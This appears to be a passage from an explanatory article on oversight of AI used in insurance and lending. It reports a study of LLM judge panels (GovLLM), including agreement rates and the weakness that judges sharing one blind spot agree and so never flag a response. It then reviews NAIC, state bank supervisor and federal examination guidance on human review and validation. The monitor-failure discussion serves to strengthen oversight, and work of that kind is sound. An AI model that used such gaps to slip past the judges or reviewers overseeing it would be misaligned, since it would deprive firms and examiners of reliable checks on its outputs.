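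Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%, from 69.1% for phi4-mini alone across the three orders. Dussert selected the judges and scored the panel on the same 49 cases, so some of this gain is probably luck. With about ten cases per criterion, the paper's estimated margin of error for each is around 30 points. Adding five annotated examples to the prompt improved three of the judges by 5 to 12 points and made no overall difference to the fourth.

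GovLLM sends a response to a human when the judges' scores for it differ by more than a set amount, on the theory that the rule itself may be unclear. The study hasn't yet tested that theory, and a bad judge can also cause disagreement. In one case, phi4-mini gave a response the lowest possible score and another judge gave it the highest. If the judges all miss the same problem, their scores will agree and this check won't flag the response.

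In the live configuration that Dussert describes, each judge scores only its own criterion, so a firm can't use disagreement between judges as a warning unless it runs the whole panel on at least a sample of its cases. GovLLM can also suspend a model whose scores decline over time, but Dussert hasn't validated this function on production data.

### What examiners ask for

American insurance examiners are about to get a standard set of questions on these matters. Twelve states began piloting the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* in March 2026. The late-summer draft has optional questionnaires on how insurers find and resolve errors, how and how often they test their systems, and whether the people who validate a system are independent of those who built it.

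Version 7.0 goes further on human review. According to Legal 500, it directs examiners to consider whether reviewers are qualified to evaluate the tool, and whether the insurer can use measures such as override and escalation rates to show that the review works. It also adds questions about which model changes trigger a new validation, and pairs its questions with requests for supporting documents so that examiners don't have to rely on management's answers alone. The working group planned to present this version for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14 to 17 November 2026.

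The draft sets no target for override rates, which is sensible because many things affect them. If an insurer reports only a low rate, the examiner can't tell whether the model is good or the reviewers are inattentive. With a catch rate from planted files and the results of random audits, the examiner could tell. Imsirovic suggested simpler evidence, an example in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. He told the NAIC working group that the most consistent answer insurers give him about governance is that a human is in the loop, but that he hadn't seen much documentation.

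The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework, a guide for state bank examiners, on 16 September 2026. It creates no new legal requirements, according to Mondaq, but it shows what examiners are likely to request. A worksheet sorts each use of AI into low, moderate or high risk, based on factors such as its effect on consumers, the degree of human oversight and the harm an error could do. Higher-risk uses call for more testing, monitoring and validation. A model that recommends whether to approve consumer loans would be hard to classify as low risk.

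PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* points out that examiners may also ask for records of recent platform changes, even from a bank that says it doesn't use AI, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. A bank that keeps a dated log of changes and reruns its old cases after each one would have those records ready.

Federal guidance is less specific. In April 2026, the federal banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk (issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2) and excluded generative and agentic AI. A language model that recommends loans therefore falls outside it, but Mondaq reports that regulators still expect banks to govern and control such systems as part of their general risk management. The Financial Stability Board, in a consultative report that preceded the state framework, also emphasised matching controls to the importance and risk of each use.
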